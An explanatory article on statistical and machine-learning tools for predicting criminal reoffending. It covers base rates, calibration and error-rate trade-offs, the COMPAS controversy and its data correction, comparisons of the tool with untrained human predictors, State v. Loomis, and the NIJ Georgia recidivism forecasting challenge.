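# Predicting individual criminal offending with machine learning: reliability, unstable base rates and policy risks

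## How population rates become one person's risk score

Criminal risk assessment uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to offend in future. Judges consult these estimates when they decide on bail or a sentence, parole boards when they decide on release, and prison and probation services when they choose a security level or an intensity of supervision. A risk assessment instrument is a scoring formula, such as a short checklist or a machine-learning model, that produces the estimate by comparing the person with others whose later records are already available. One person's score therefore begins as a group's base rate, which is the share of a defined group that has the predicted outcome within a stated period. Much of the trouble with these instruments comes from base rates that differ between places or change over time.

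Prison and probation staff in England and Wales routinely calculate individual risk scores using the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a long questionnaire with several scoring formulas. Statewatch's *UK* report of April 2025 records 9,420 assessments in one January week. One of the formulas needs only gender, offence type, the number of previous sanctions, and the person's age at the first sanction and at the current conviction. It returns one percentage for reoffending within a year and another for reoffending within two years.

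In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, Berk (2021) distinguishes forecasting places from forecasting people. A place forecast projects recorded crimes forward in time to estimate where and when the next ones will cluster. A risk assessment uses the features of past offenders to forecast one individual's conduct, with little regard to where or when it will occur. Police forces do both, and the second is called person-based predictive policing. Amnesty International UK, which wants the technology banned, found in 2025 that at least 33 British forces had used prediction tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals (Prolific North, *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*).

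### Arrests and convictions stand in for offending

Risk instruments predict a proxy for offending, usually an arrest or a conviction, because nobody has a record of all offences. The British Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026), for example, defines a "proven reoffence" as an offence that someone commits within one year of release, sentence or caution, and that leads to a conviction or caution within that year or the six months after it. This definition excludes offences that take the court longer to decide, and most offences prosecuted by someone other than the police, such as benefit fraud.

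The guide says that such records understate offending. It cites a 2003 survey suggesting that about 3.8 million people in England and Wales had committed an offence in the previous year, while the official cohort for 2005–06 contained some 629,000. It describes that cohort as a small and probably unrepresentative sample of active offenders.

An undercount of offending would do little harm to a risk ranking if it affected everyone equally, but it may be uneven. Berk accepts that racial animus can motivate some arrests for minor offences and that police sometimes overcharge to give prosecutors leverage, and he regards flawed data as a bigger source of unfairness than the algorithms. But he also argues that patrols go largely where residents call for them, and that police solve fewer crimes in poor neighbourhoods, so records there may leave out more offending than records elsewhere. These biases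 can exist together, and arrest data alone cannot show which is larger. Chicago's shooting data offer one of the few outside checks.

### Parole tables in Illinois

The method is nearly a century old. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and classified them on 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. On each item, a man earned one point if men in his category had violated parole less often than average. Burgess added up the points and tabulated the violation rate at each total. His table, published in 1928, covers 1,000 men. Among the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points. Few men had such extreme scores. The largest group, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a violation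 rate of 44%, which is much less useful to a parole board. Ohlin and Duncan later examined 22 published tables of this kind and found that the tables cut prediction errors by an average of only 16%, compared with predicting the most common outcome for everybody.

Illinois prisons adopted Burgess's tool in 1933 and used versions of it for decades. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace its roots to the belief that crime comes mostly from an inborn inferior class. Sentences in that period were often open-ended, and they argue that the scores served to separate "normals", whom a parole board could release, from incorrigibles, whom it should hold as long as the law allowed. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. His items included race, "mental age" and social types such as "hobo", and almost all of them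 were fixed by the time of sentencing, so the score could barely reflect whether a prisoner had reformed. The evidence for this purpose is partly circumstantial. Burgess wrote little about biological causes and most early authors did not state such a purpose, so Stevenson and Cox infer it from his inputs, his language and the function of the tool. They also say that the tool's origins are not enough reason to reject present use, and that statistical prediction is not necessarily worse than a judge's intuition.

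### From attributes to a probability

Burgess gave every item the same weight. Many later instruments use logistic regression, which estimates from past cases how much each attribute should count. It works in log-odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and the natural logarithm of the odds is a quantity to which one can simply add and subtract:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

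The *x*'s are the person's attributes, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their weights, and *b*₀ is the intercept. Training the model means finding the weights and intercept that make the recorded outcomes of past cases most probable.

A hypothetical instrument predicts arrest within two years in a population where 20% are arrested in that time. It measures each attribute as a distance from the average, so the intercept is the log-odds for an average person, which is close to the log-odds of the base rate, −1.39. Each year below the average age of 34 adds 0.05, and each previous conviction above the average of four adds 0.12. A man of 24 with nine convictions gets 0.5 for his age and 0.6 for his record, which raises his log-odds from −1.39 to −0.29. That converts to odds of 0.75, or a probability of 0.75/1.75, which is 43%.

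If the base rate falls to 10%, because police make fewer arrests or because people commit fewer crimes, the correct intercept becomes about −2.20. If the weights still hold, the same man's risk is now 25%, although nothing about him has changed. An agency that kept the old intercept would still report 43%. Replacing the intercept is a simple form of recalibration, but it works only if the weights still hold after the change, and someone must first notice that the base rate has changed.

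Berk also objects to these weights because officials want probabilities, and the same log-odds weight changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting risk. In the example, five extra convictions raise a 20% risk to 31%, but a 2% risk to only 3.6%.

A random forest replaces the single equation with many decision trees. The computer draws a random sample of past cases and grows a tree by repeatedly dividing them with questions such as "under 25?", considering only a random selection of the attributes at each division. It repeats this perhaps 500 times with fresh samples. Each tree then places a new person in a group of past cases that match him on its questions. The forecast is either the majority vote of the trees or the share of each group that had the outcome, averaged across the trees. This lets the model pick up combinations that an analyst would have to write into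 a regression by hand, such as a youthful record that matters only for certain offences. Berk reports that such methods do about as well as regression where the relationships are simple and substantially better where they are complex. But his list of steps requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the training cases, so a forest is no safer than a regression when base rates change.

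### The reference class problem

All of these methods estimate one person's risk from the past rate in some group, the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that any individual belongs to many such classes, and that different classes give different probabilities. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, illustrates this with an invented woman, Emily, who is white, 20 years old and has a score of 8 on some instrument. Hu's figures, with equal numbers of people in every subgroup, imply these rates:

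| Reference class (all with a score of 8) | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Every row gives a correct rate for a group that includes Emily. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the rate may not stabilize as the group narrows. Here it falls from 80% to 65%, then rises to 70%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sees little evidence that the rate would stabilize in real cases and doubts that anyone could collect such evidence, since each added detail shrinks the matching group until only the individual is left.

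The number of past cases that match a given person falls quickly as attributes are added. If yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 past cases evenly, about 312 cases match after five attributes, and an observed rate of 30% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. After ten attributes, about ten cases match and the margin is nearer thirty points. After fourteen, the average is less than one case. Regression compensates by using data from people who share only some of the attributes, on the assumption that, for example, a previous conviction adds the same amount to the log-odds at age 20 as at 50. The estimate looks individual, but it rests partly on that assumption rather than on data from closely similar people. The same problem arises in medicine, where Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid models built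 on different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

A "30% risk" is most safely read as a count of past cases, meaning that about 30 in 100 cases with this profile had the recorded outcome. Dawid calls this "individualized" risk and distinguishes it from individual risk, a chance that would belong to the person himself. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) attributes much of the confusion to wording that assigns the risk to the offender when the number comes entirely from the reference group. Whether one can put a margin of error around the personal chance is a separate dispute. The count also doesn't show why someone is at risk. Stevenson and Cox imagine a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich, who is certainly at high risk of stealing it. A fixed trait and a bad situation can produce the same percentage, though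 they call for very different responses.

A person's chance of offending may not be a fixed quantity. Dawid describes an urn with one red and one green ball, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at some value, but the draws create that value, so it does not exist before the first draw. He suggests that this is relevant to criminal careers, where each offence may make the next one more likely.

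Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information, and the forecasts of each match the observed rates in every subset that the information can define, then their forecasts must agree in the long run. Risk is then well defined relative to a given file on a person, though a fuller file can give a different number. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that nobody can measure an individual probability, but data can refute a model whose average forecast for a large group misses the group's actual rate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that modellers construct, and concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this view there is no single true number to find, but a court still has to decide which facts go into the file, and that decision changes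 the score.

### Measuring a score on 1,000 people

Suppose an instrument sorts 1,000 people into three bands, and two years later the records look like this:

| Band and predicted risk | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (40%) | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Medium (20%) | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Low (10%) | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate is 20%. The instrument is perfectly calibrated because the observed rate in each band equals the predicted rate. In the 40% band, for example, the outcome occurred for 100 of 250 people. Formally, P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *r*) = *r*, where *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurred and *s* is the score. An instrument that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 20% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for telling them apart. Calibration across everyone also does not guarantee calibration among women or among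 20-year-olds. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, because one can always form a group from the people on whom an instrument errs.

The AUC measures how well the bands rank people with a new arrest above people without one. Pairing each of the 200 people with a new arrest with each of the 800 without one gives 160,000 pairs. The person with the arrest is in the higher band in 87,500 pairs, and the two are in the same band in 47,500, each of which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 111,250/160,000, or about 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

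The other measures need a cut-off, so let an official flag the high band. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, here 100 of 250, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who carry a flag, 150 of 800, or about 19%. These are easy to mix up. The same 150 people make up 19% of those with no new arrest and 60% of those with a flag, and a critic and a defender of the instrument can each quote a correct figure. (Berk attaches the name "false positive" to missed failures on parole, so it pays to check which error an author means.)

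The likelihood ratio is the share of people flagged among those who will have the outcome, divided by the share flagged among those who will not. Here the shares are 50% and 18.75%, so the ratio is about 2.7. Multiplying the pre-flag odds of 0.25 by this ratio gives post-flag odds of about 0.67, which is the same 40% PPV as before. If the base rate drops to 10% and the ratio stays the same, the PPV falls to 23%. The AUC is still 0.70 if the scores within each group are distributed as before. Reporting only the AUC can therefore hide a calibration failure in which people given a 40% risk actually have a 23% risk.

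### Outcome windows and calendar periods

A base rate also depends on the outcome window, the period in which the predicted event counts, such as two years after release. Suppose a person has a constant 2% chance of a first new arrest in each month. The chance of getting through *n* months without an arrest is 0.98ⁿ, so the risk of arrest is about 21.5% over one year, 38% over two and 52% over three. Comparing a one-year rate from one country with a three-year rate from another therefore does not show which population is more dangerous.

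Even if two instruments both use a two-year window, their rates may not be comparable when one followed people released in 1995 and the other people released in 2015, because policing, drug markets or the parole rules may have changed in between. Some delay in the data is unavoidable, because no one can check a two-year forecast on people who left prison last year. Even with a one-year window, the latest British figures in July 2026 described people who had entered the cohort between July and September 2024.

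Illinois's 1938 parole table was based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935. Schuessler recounts that when Hakeem tested it on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were about 13% lower on average than the table predicted, and had declined at every level of the score. Even a board that released only the best risks would have expected too many violations. Ohlin confirmed the drift on 8,013 men paroled from 1936 to 1944. Parole lasted five years, but the number of violators in the first year bore a steady relation to the five-year total, so he could update the table annually from first-year results instead of waiting for full outcomes. The updated table predicted overall violation rates reasonably well, but Schuessler noted that this did not guarantee it could forecast individual outcomes any better than the overall rate alone.

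## COMPAS in Broward County: accuracy and errors over two years

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that the American company Northpointe, now called equivant, released in 1998. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that more than a million people have been assessed with it. Staff collect answers to 137 questions from the defendant and official records, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10 for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The general score is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

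The scores are ranks, so an 8 means that the person falls in about the eighth tenth of some comparison population, not that they have an 80% risk. Northpointe has kept the weights secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess needs.

### What ProPublica found

Four journalists at the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS scores against later arrests in Broward County, Florida (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). *Machine Bias*, their article, begins with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two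 years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

Two cases can't show a pattern, and age may explain much of the difference between these two. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, with criminal record and other factors held constant. The full dataset provides stronger evidence. The reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, because it used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They then searched court records for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found matching errors in 3.75% of them. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

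The main comparison covers 7,214 people. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag. The false negative rate in the table is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
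| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged with a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Some critics objected that a medium score should not count as a flag. But when only high scores counted, 16% of Black defendants who were not arrested again were flagged, compared with 5% of white defendants, which is a wider gap in relative terms.

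ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age, sex, number of prior offences and later outcome. This is weaker evidence than the table because COMPAS does not take race as an input and the regression controlled for only a few factors, so the 45% may partly reflect other inputs that differ between the groups.

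Northpointe replied that the reporters had chosen the wrong measure. It argued that the test should be whether a flag means the same thing for everyone who gets one. That was roughly true here, since 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest. Researchers call equal PPV between groups predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised the investigation, checked calibration across the whole range of scores and found that Black and white defendants with the same score had new arrests at about the same rate.

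ProPublica estimated that 61% of men whom COMPAS labelled high-risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of high-risk women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. This is another example of the reference class problem, because the company could defend the score as calibrated by race even though the high-risk label overstated women's risk relative to men's.

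### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect instrument can deliver together when base rates differ. The proof needs only the definitions. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The instrument correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

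FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. If both groups in Broward had the overall PPV of 61% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, the formula would give a false positive rate of 42% at the Black base rate and 26% at the white one. The difference in base rates would by itself produce a gap of about 16 percentage points, compared with the 21 that the reporters found.

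Equalizing the error rates would create a different disparity between Black and white defendants. If COMPAS had the overall false positive and false negative rates in both groups, a high-risk flag would multiply every defendant's odds of a new arrest by about 1.9. A flagged Black defendant would then have a 67% chance of a new arrest, and a flagged white defendant a 56% chance. Northpointe could fairly object that the flag meant different things for the two groups, and that the county was treating white defendants as high-risk on weaker grounds.

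Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores without a cut-off. As Chouldechova summarizes it, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups and the same average for reoffenders in both groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated instrument gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 30%. In group A, 70 of 100 people get the higher score, so 42 + 9 = 51 will have a new arrest. In group B, 30 of 100 get it, so 18 + 21 = 39 will. These are the Broward base rates. The 49 people in group A without a new arrest have an average score of 47%, compared with 36% for the 61 in group B. The instrument gives people with the same risk the same score, but group A has more people in the higher band, including more who are not arrested again.

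The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise an agency has to choose which measure to prefer, and mathematics alone can't determine that choice. Chouldechova points out that it depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag added 30 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 6.4 more days than white defendants. If a flag brought extra help instead, the same gap could be an advantage to Black defendants.

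In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue that the unequal error rates follow mathematically from unequal arrest rates, so the error rates alone do not show that the instrument is biased. This seems right for arrests, but if Broward police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

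### An outcome window applied to only some people

The base rates were also wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people in the file had been scored. The reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so they could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. They applied this cutoff only to people with no new arrest. Someone scored in October 2014, for example, stayed in the file only if they were arrested again. As a result, the file contained 998 people scored after the cutoff, all of whom had a new arrest.

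Barenstein removed these 998 people and recalculated the results:

| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| People with a new arrest within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, everyone | 61% | 52% |
| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
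| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

The error had inflated the base rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about 24%. The investigation's most famous finding still holds. The correction removed only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rates did not change. The false negative rates hardly changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 people removed, compared with 63% of the others with new arrests.

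Correcting the data changes the results that depend on the base rate. Angwin and colleagues described COMPAS as somewhat better than a coin flip because 61% of flagged people had a new arrest. In the corrected file, this share (the PPV) is 52%. The right comparison is the base rate of 36%, because that is the PPV that flagging people at random would give. The flag's likelihood ratio stays at about 1.9, so COMPAS distinguished people who had a new arrest from those who did not as well as it did in the original data.

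The correction also changes the figures in Northpointe's defence, because the company used the same file and missed the mistake. After the correction, 48% of flagged people had no new arrest, up from 39%, and 24% of people with a low score did have one, down from 31%. The difference in PPV between Black and white defendants grows from about four percentage points to about six, so predictive parity holds a little less well than the company had argued. Barenstein does not suggest that Northpointe made a similar mistake when it built COMPAS. But the file had become a standard test for research on algorithmic fairness, and most researchers had used it unchanged.

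### COMPAS against untrained people

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people do without it, using 1,000 defendants from the same Broward file. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their age, sex, current charge and criminal record. After each description, the participant predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, then saw whether the prediction was correct.

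Bansak's *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2018) reports that participants were right 62% of the time on average, with individual accuracy ranging from 38% to 80%. Twenty people judged each defendant, and taking their majority answer raised accuracy to 67%. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and the difference from the majority answer was not statistically significant. The participants also made more false positive errors about Black defendants, even though the descriptions did not mention race. A second group who saw the defendant's race was almost equally accurate.

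Dressel and Farid then trained logistic regressions. One that used seven attributes was 66.6% accurate, and one that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel said that the results, along with earlier work on fairness, "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of predicting recidivism".

That conclusion goes further than the experiment. A two-attribute formula that matches COMPAS is a good reason to doubt that a county needs a secret commercial product, but the formula is still a statistical prediction. equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested it on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That can explain little of the result, because Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, trained a simple regression on 6,214 of the Broward defendants, tested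 it on the other 1,000, and found it 68% accurate. They did not test it in another county or a later period, where the base rate might differ.

COMPAS has some predictive value, but not a lot. Its accuracy in the published file is 65%, compared with 55% for predicting that nobody will be arrested again. After Barenstein's correction, the figures are 66% and 64%. Accuracy is a crude measure because it ignores how well the scores rank people on the same side of the cut-off. Using the full range of scores, ProPublica estimated that COMPAS ranks the riskier of two people higher about 66% of the time. Northpointe had found 68% in its own study, where it cited a rule of thumb that an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70 indicates "low to moderate" accuracy.

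Holsinger and colleagues objected that the experiment gave participants two advantages. The participants saw only facts relevant to risk, whereas real case files contain a lot of irrelevant and potentially misleading material, and they got immediate feedback, which judges rarely do. Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as the crowd's estimate of the risk, and found that it was badly calibrated because the crowd was too confident at both ends of the scale. Two statistical models trained on the same attributes gave more reliable probabilities.

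Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants, who estimated probabilities instead of answering yes or no. They randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. They used four sets of cases with different base rates, and in two of the sets they randomly varied how much information each participant saw.

In the original setting, the results were nearly the same as in the original study. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it. They overestimated the risk even though the experimenters had repeatedly told all of them the base rate. COMPAS did no better on this task than predicting that nobody would be arrested,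 so the result is stronger evidence of human error than of the instrument's quality.

To vary the amount of information, Lin and colleagues used cases from another instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers ten areas such as employment and substance use. Given only a few facts, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as the models did. Describing all ten areas improved the models' rankings but not the people's. In one group of probationers, 9% later went back to prison or jail. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with 74% for the riskiest half according to the LSI-R and 80% according to a new regression.

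My reading of these studies (to put it in the plainest terms) would be too strong if it said that formulas always win.

The evidence on feedback and information is strong because participants were randomly assigned to receive them. The evidence on base rates is weaker because the four sets of cases differed in place, outcome and instrument as well as base rate. None of the participants were judges, so the experiments can't show whether a score improves decisions in court.

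### State v. Loomis

Two months after the ProPublica investigation, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether judges in that state could consider COMPAS at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, along with a caution that the scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge mentioned the scores, among other factors, when he ruled out probation, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

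The court ruled unanimously against Loomis. According to equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it held that judges may consider COMPAS within certain limits. It also held that the score had not been decisive in this case because other, independent factors supported the sentence. By that reasoning, using the score was permissible partly because the judge could have justified the sentence without it.

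The court also required written warnings for judges who receive the scores. One is that COMPAS relies on group data, so it can identify a high-risk group but cannot tell whether a particular member of it will reoffend. CloudNine, a legal technology company, lists four others:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and no one had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin.
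- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Agencies must keep monitoring such instruments and re-norming them as populations change.

Re-norming recalculates which raw scores belong in each tenth of the population. If defendants become older or have shorter records, a man whose record is unchanged may move from a 6 to an 8 because he now ranks higher among them. This keeps the ranks up to date but does not show how many people with an 8 are arrested within two years. To find that out, Wisconsin would have to follow its own defendants for two years and count the arrests, using the same cut-off date for everyone.

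## The US forecasting contest and models that disagree about the same person

Two attributes predicted rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. Either extra information adds little, or COMPAS makes poor use of it. Machine learning could show which is true, because it can search many attributes for patterns that an analyst would miss. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, says that machine-learned instruments have spread little, perhaps partly because they are opaque. One of the few is a random forest built for Pennsylvania's parole board.

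In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, offered prizes for the best forecasts of which parolees in Georgia would be arrested. More than 70 teams took part.

### Forecasting arrests in Georgia

The data covered more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) lists the predictors: age group, race and sex, education, the crime of conviction, previous arrests and parole revocations, supervision conditions and the rough area of residence. Teams could add outside data. The outcome was an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour. NIJ gave the teams full records for a random 70% of the parolees. The teams had to forecast the outcomes of the other 7,807, which NIJ withheld.

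The contest had three rounds, one for each year on parole. After each round, NIJ removed the people who had already been arrested, so the year-two base rate covers only people who were not arrested in year one. Among men in the test set, the yearly rates were 31%, 25% and 21%, which means 59% were arrested within three years.

NIJ measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

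Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *A*)²

Here *f* is a person's forecast probability and *A* is 1 if police arrested them that year and 0 if not. A forecast of 30% adds 0.49 to the sum if the person is arrested and 0.09 if not, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 50% for everybody always scores 0.25. Forecasting the base rate *p* for everybody scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.215 for men in year one and 0.164 in year three. The score therefore improves as arrests become rarer, even if the forecaster has no skill. The winning scores improved over the three years by about as much as the baselines did.

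The baselines in this table are the best that White and colleagues got from average arrest rates by age, race and sex:

| | Base rate | Best baseline | Best entry | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 31% | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10% |
| Men, year 2 | 25% | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17% |
| Men, year 3 | 21% | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9% |
| Women, year 1 | 22% | 0.170 | 0.154 | 10% |
| Women, year 2 | 18% | 0.145 | 0.120 | 18% |
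| Women, year 3 | 15% | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11% |

(White and colleagues print 0.190 as the women's baseline in year one, but that is the average for both sexes. The women's figure follows from that average and the men's score. The best entries are from the official results of the National Institute of Justice.)

The winning forecasts separated people much better than demographics did, even though they reduced the Brier score by only 10%. The Brier score of calibrated forecasts equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of the forecasts, where *p* is the base rate. For men in year one, this gives the demographic forecasts a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points around the base rate of 31%, and the winning forecasts, if calibrated, about 16 points. The winning model would often distinguish a man with a 15% risk from one with a 47% risk. That could help a parole office decide whom to visit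 more often, though the second man would still be more likely than not to avoid arrest that year.

The larger gains in year two should be treated with more caution. From the second round on, NIJ added data about supervision, such as delinquency reports and programme attendance, but it supplied each person's average over all three years. A forecast of an arrest in year two could therefore draw on later events, which no parole officer could have known about at the time. It is unclear how much this improved the forecasts, but the year-one results are a safer guide to real use.

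The choice of method seems to have mattered less than the data. Teams used regression, random forests and neural networks, and the year-one winner, CrimeFree, combined many models. It scored 0.1900 for men, compared with 0.1922 for the small team in fourth place. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) compared four methods on the same data. Gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, was 73.7% accurate. Linear discriminant analysis, a much older linear method, reached 71.5%, and logistic regression only 65.6%. I would not rely on these figures, because the gap between the two linear methods is odd and the paper gives the dataset as about ten times its real size.

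NIJ split the parolees at random, so the people in the test set came from the same state and the same years as those in the training set. The contest therefore did not test how models perform when base rates change. A model that did well in it could still overpredict reoffending among people released in 2021.

NIJ also gave prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair. It counted a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of reoffending and measured the gap between the false positive rates of Black and white parolees. Each entry's score was one minus the Brier score, multiplied by one minus this gap. With base rates this low, a team could avoid any penalty by keeping every forecast below 50%, as all the demographic baselines did. In *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, Wheeler (2021) writes that his team deliberately biased its predictions to meet the fairness rule.

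Tiny differences could also affect a team's ranking under the rule. The team TrueFit had the most accurate forecasts for women in year three but finished outside the top five for fairness because of a gap of half a percentage point in false positive rates. The fairness winner, IdleSpeculation, had no penalty.

Claims of improvement are hard to interpret without a stated measure and baseline. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but the state's announcement does not explain how they calculated this. A large percentage gain can reflect a weak baseline. In the Georgia data, predictions based only on age, race and sex beat a coin flip by 42% for women in year two. The missing explanation matters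 because Michigan's classifications affect how freely prisoners can move and which courses they can take.

### High scores on small samples

Published results for models of violence are often much better than the Georgia contest would suggest. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies published up to September 2025 on black-box models, whose internal workings are hard for people to follow. The studies described 40 models, mostly random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but the reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 of the studies and low in only three.

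Many of the models were built on too few violent events for their number of predictors. If 60 of 1,000 prisoners commit a violent offence and a researcher tries 30 predictors, there are only two events per predictor, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. Kozhevnikova and colleagues applied guidelines that recommend more than 20 events per predictor for flexible models. Six of the 40 models met this standard, while 20 had fewer than ten events per predictor. In six studies, the predictors may also have been part of the outcome's definition, which would make prediction look easier than it is.

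Only eight studies reported calibration, and only three tested a model on new data from another place or period. A prison service could therefore seldom tell from these papers whether about 20% of people given a 20% risk would go on to offend, or whether the model would work on its own prisoners. One study that carried out all the recommended steps found that its models generalized poorly.

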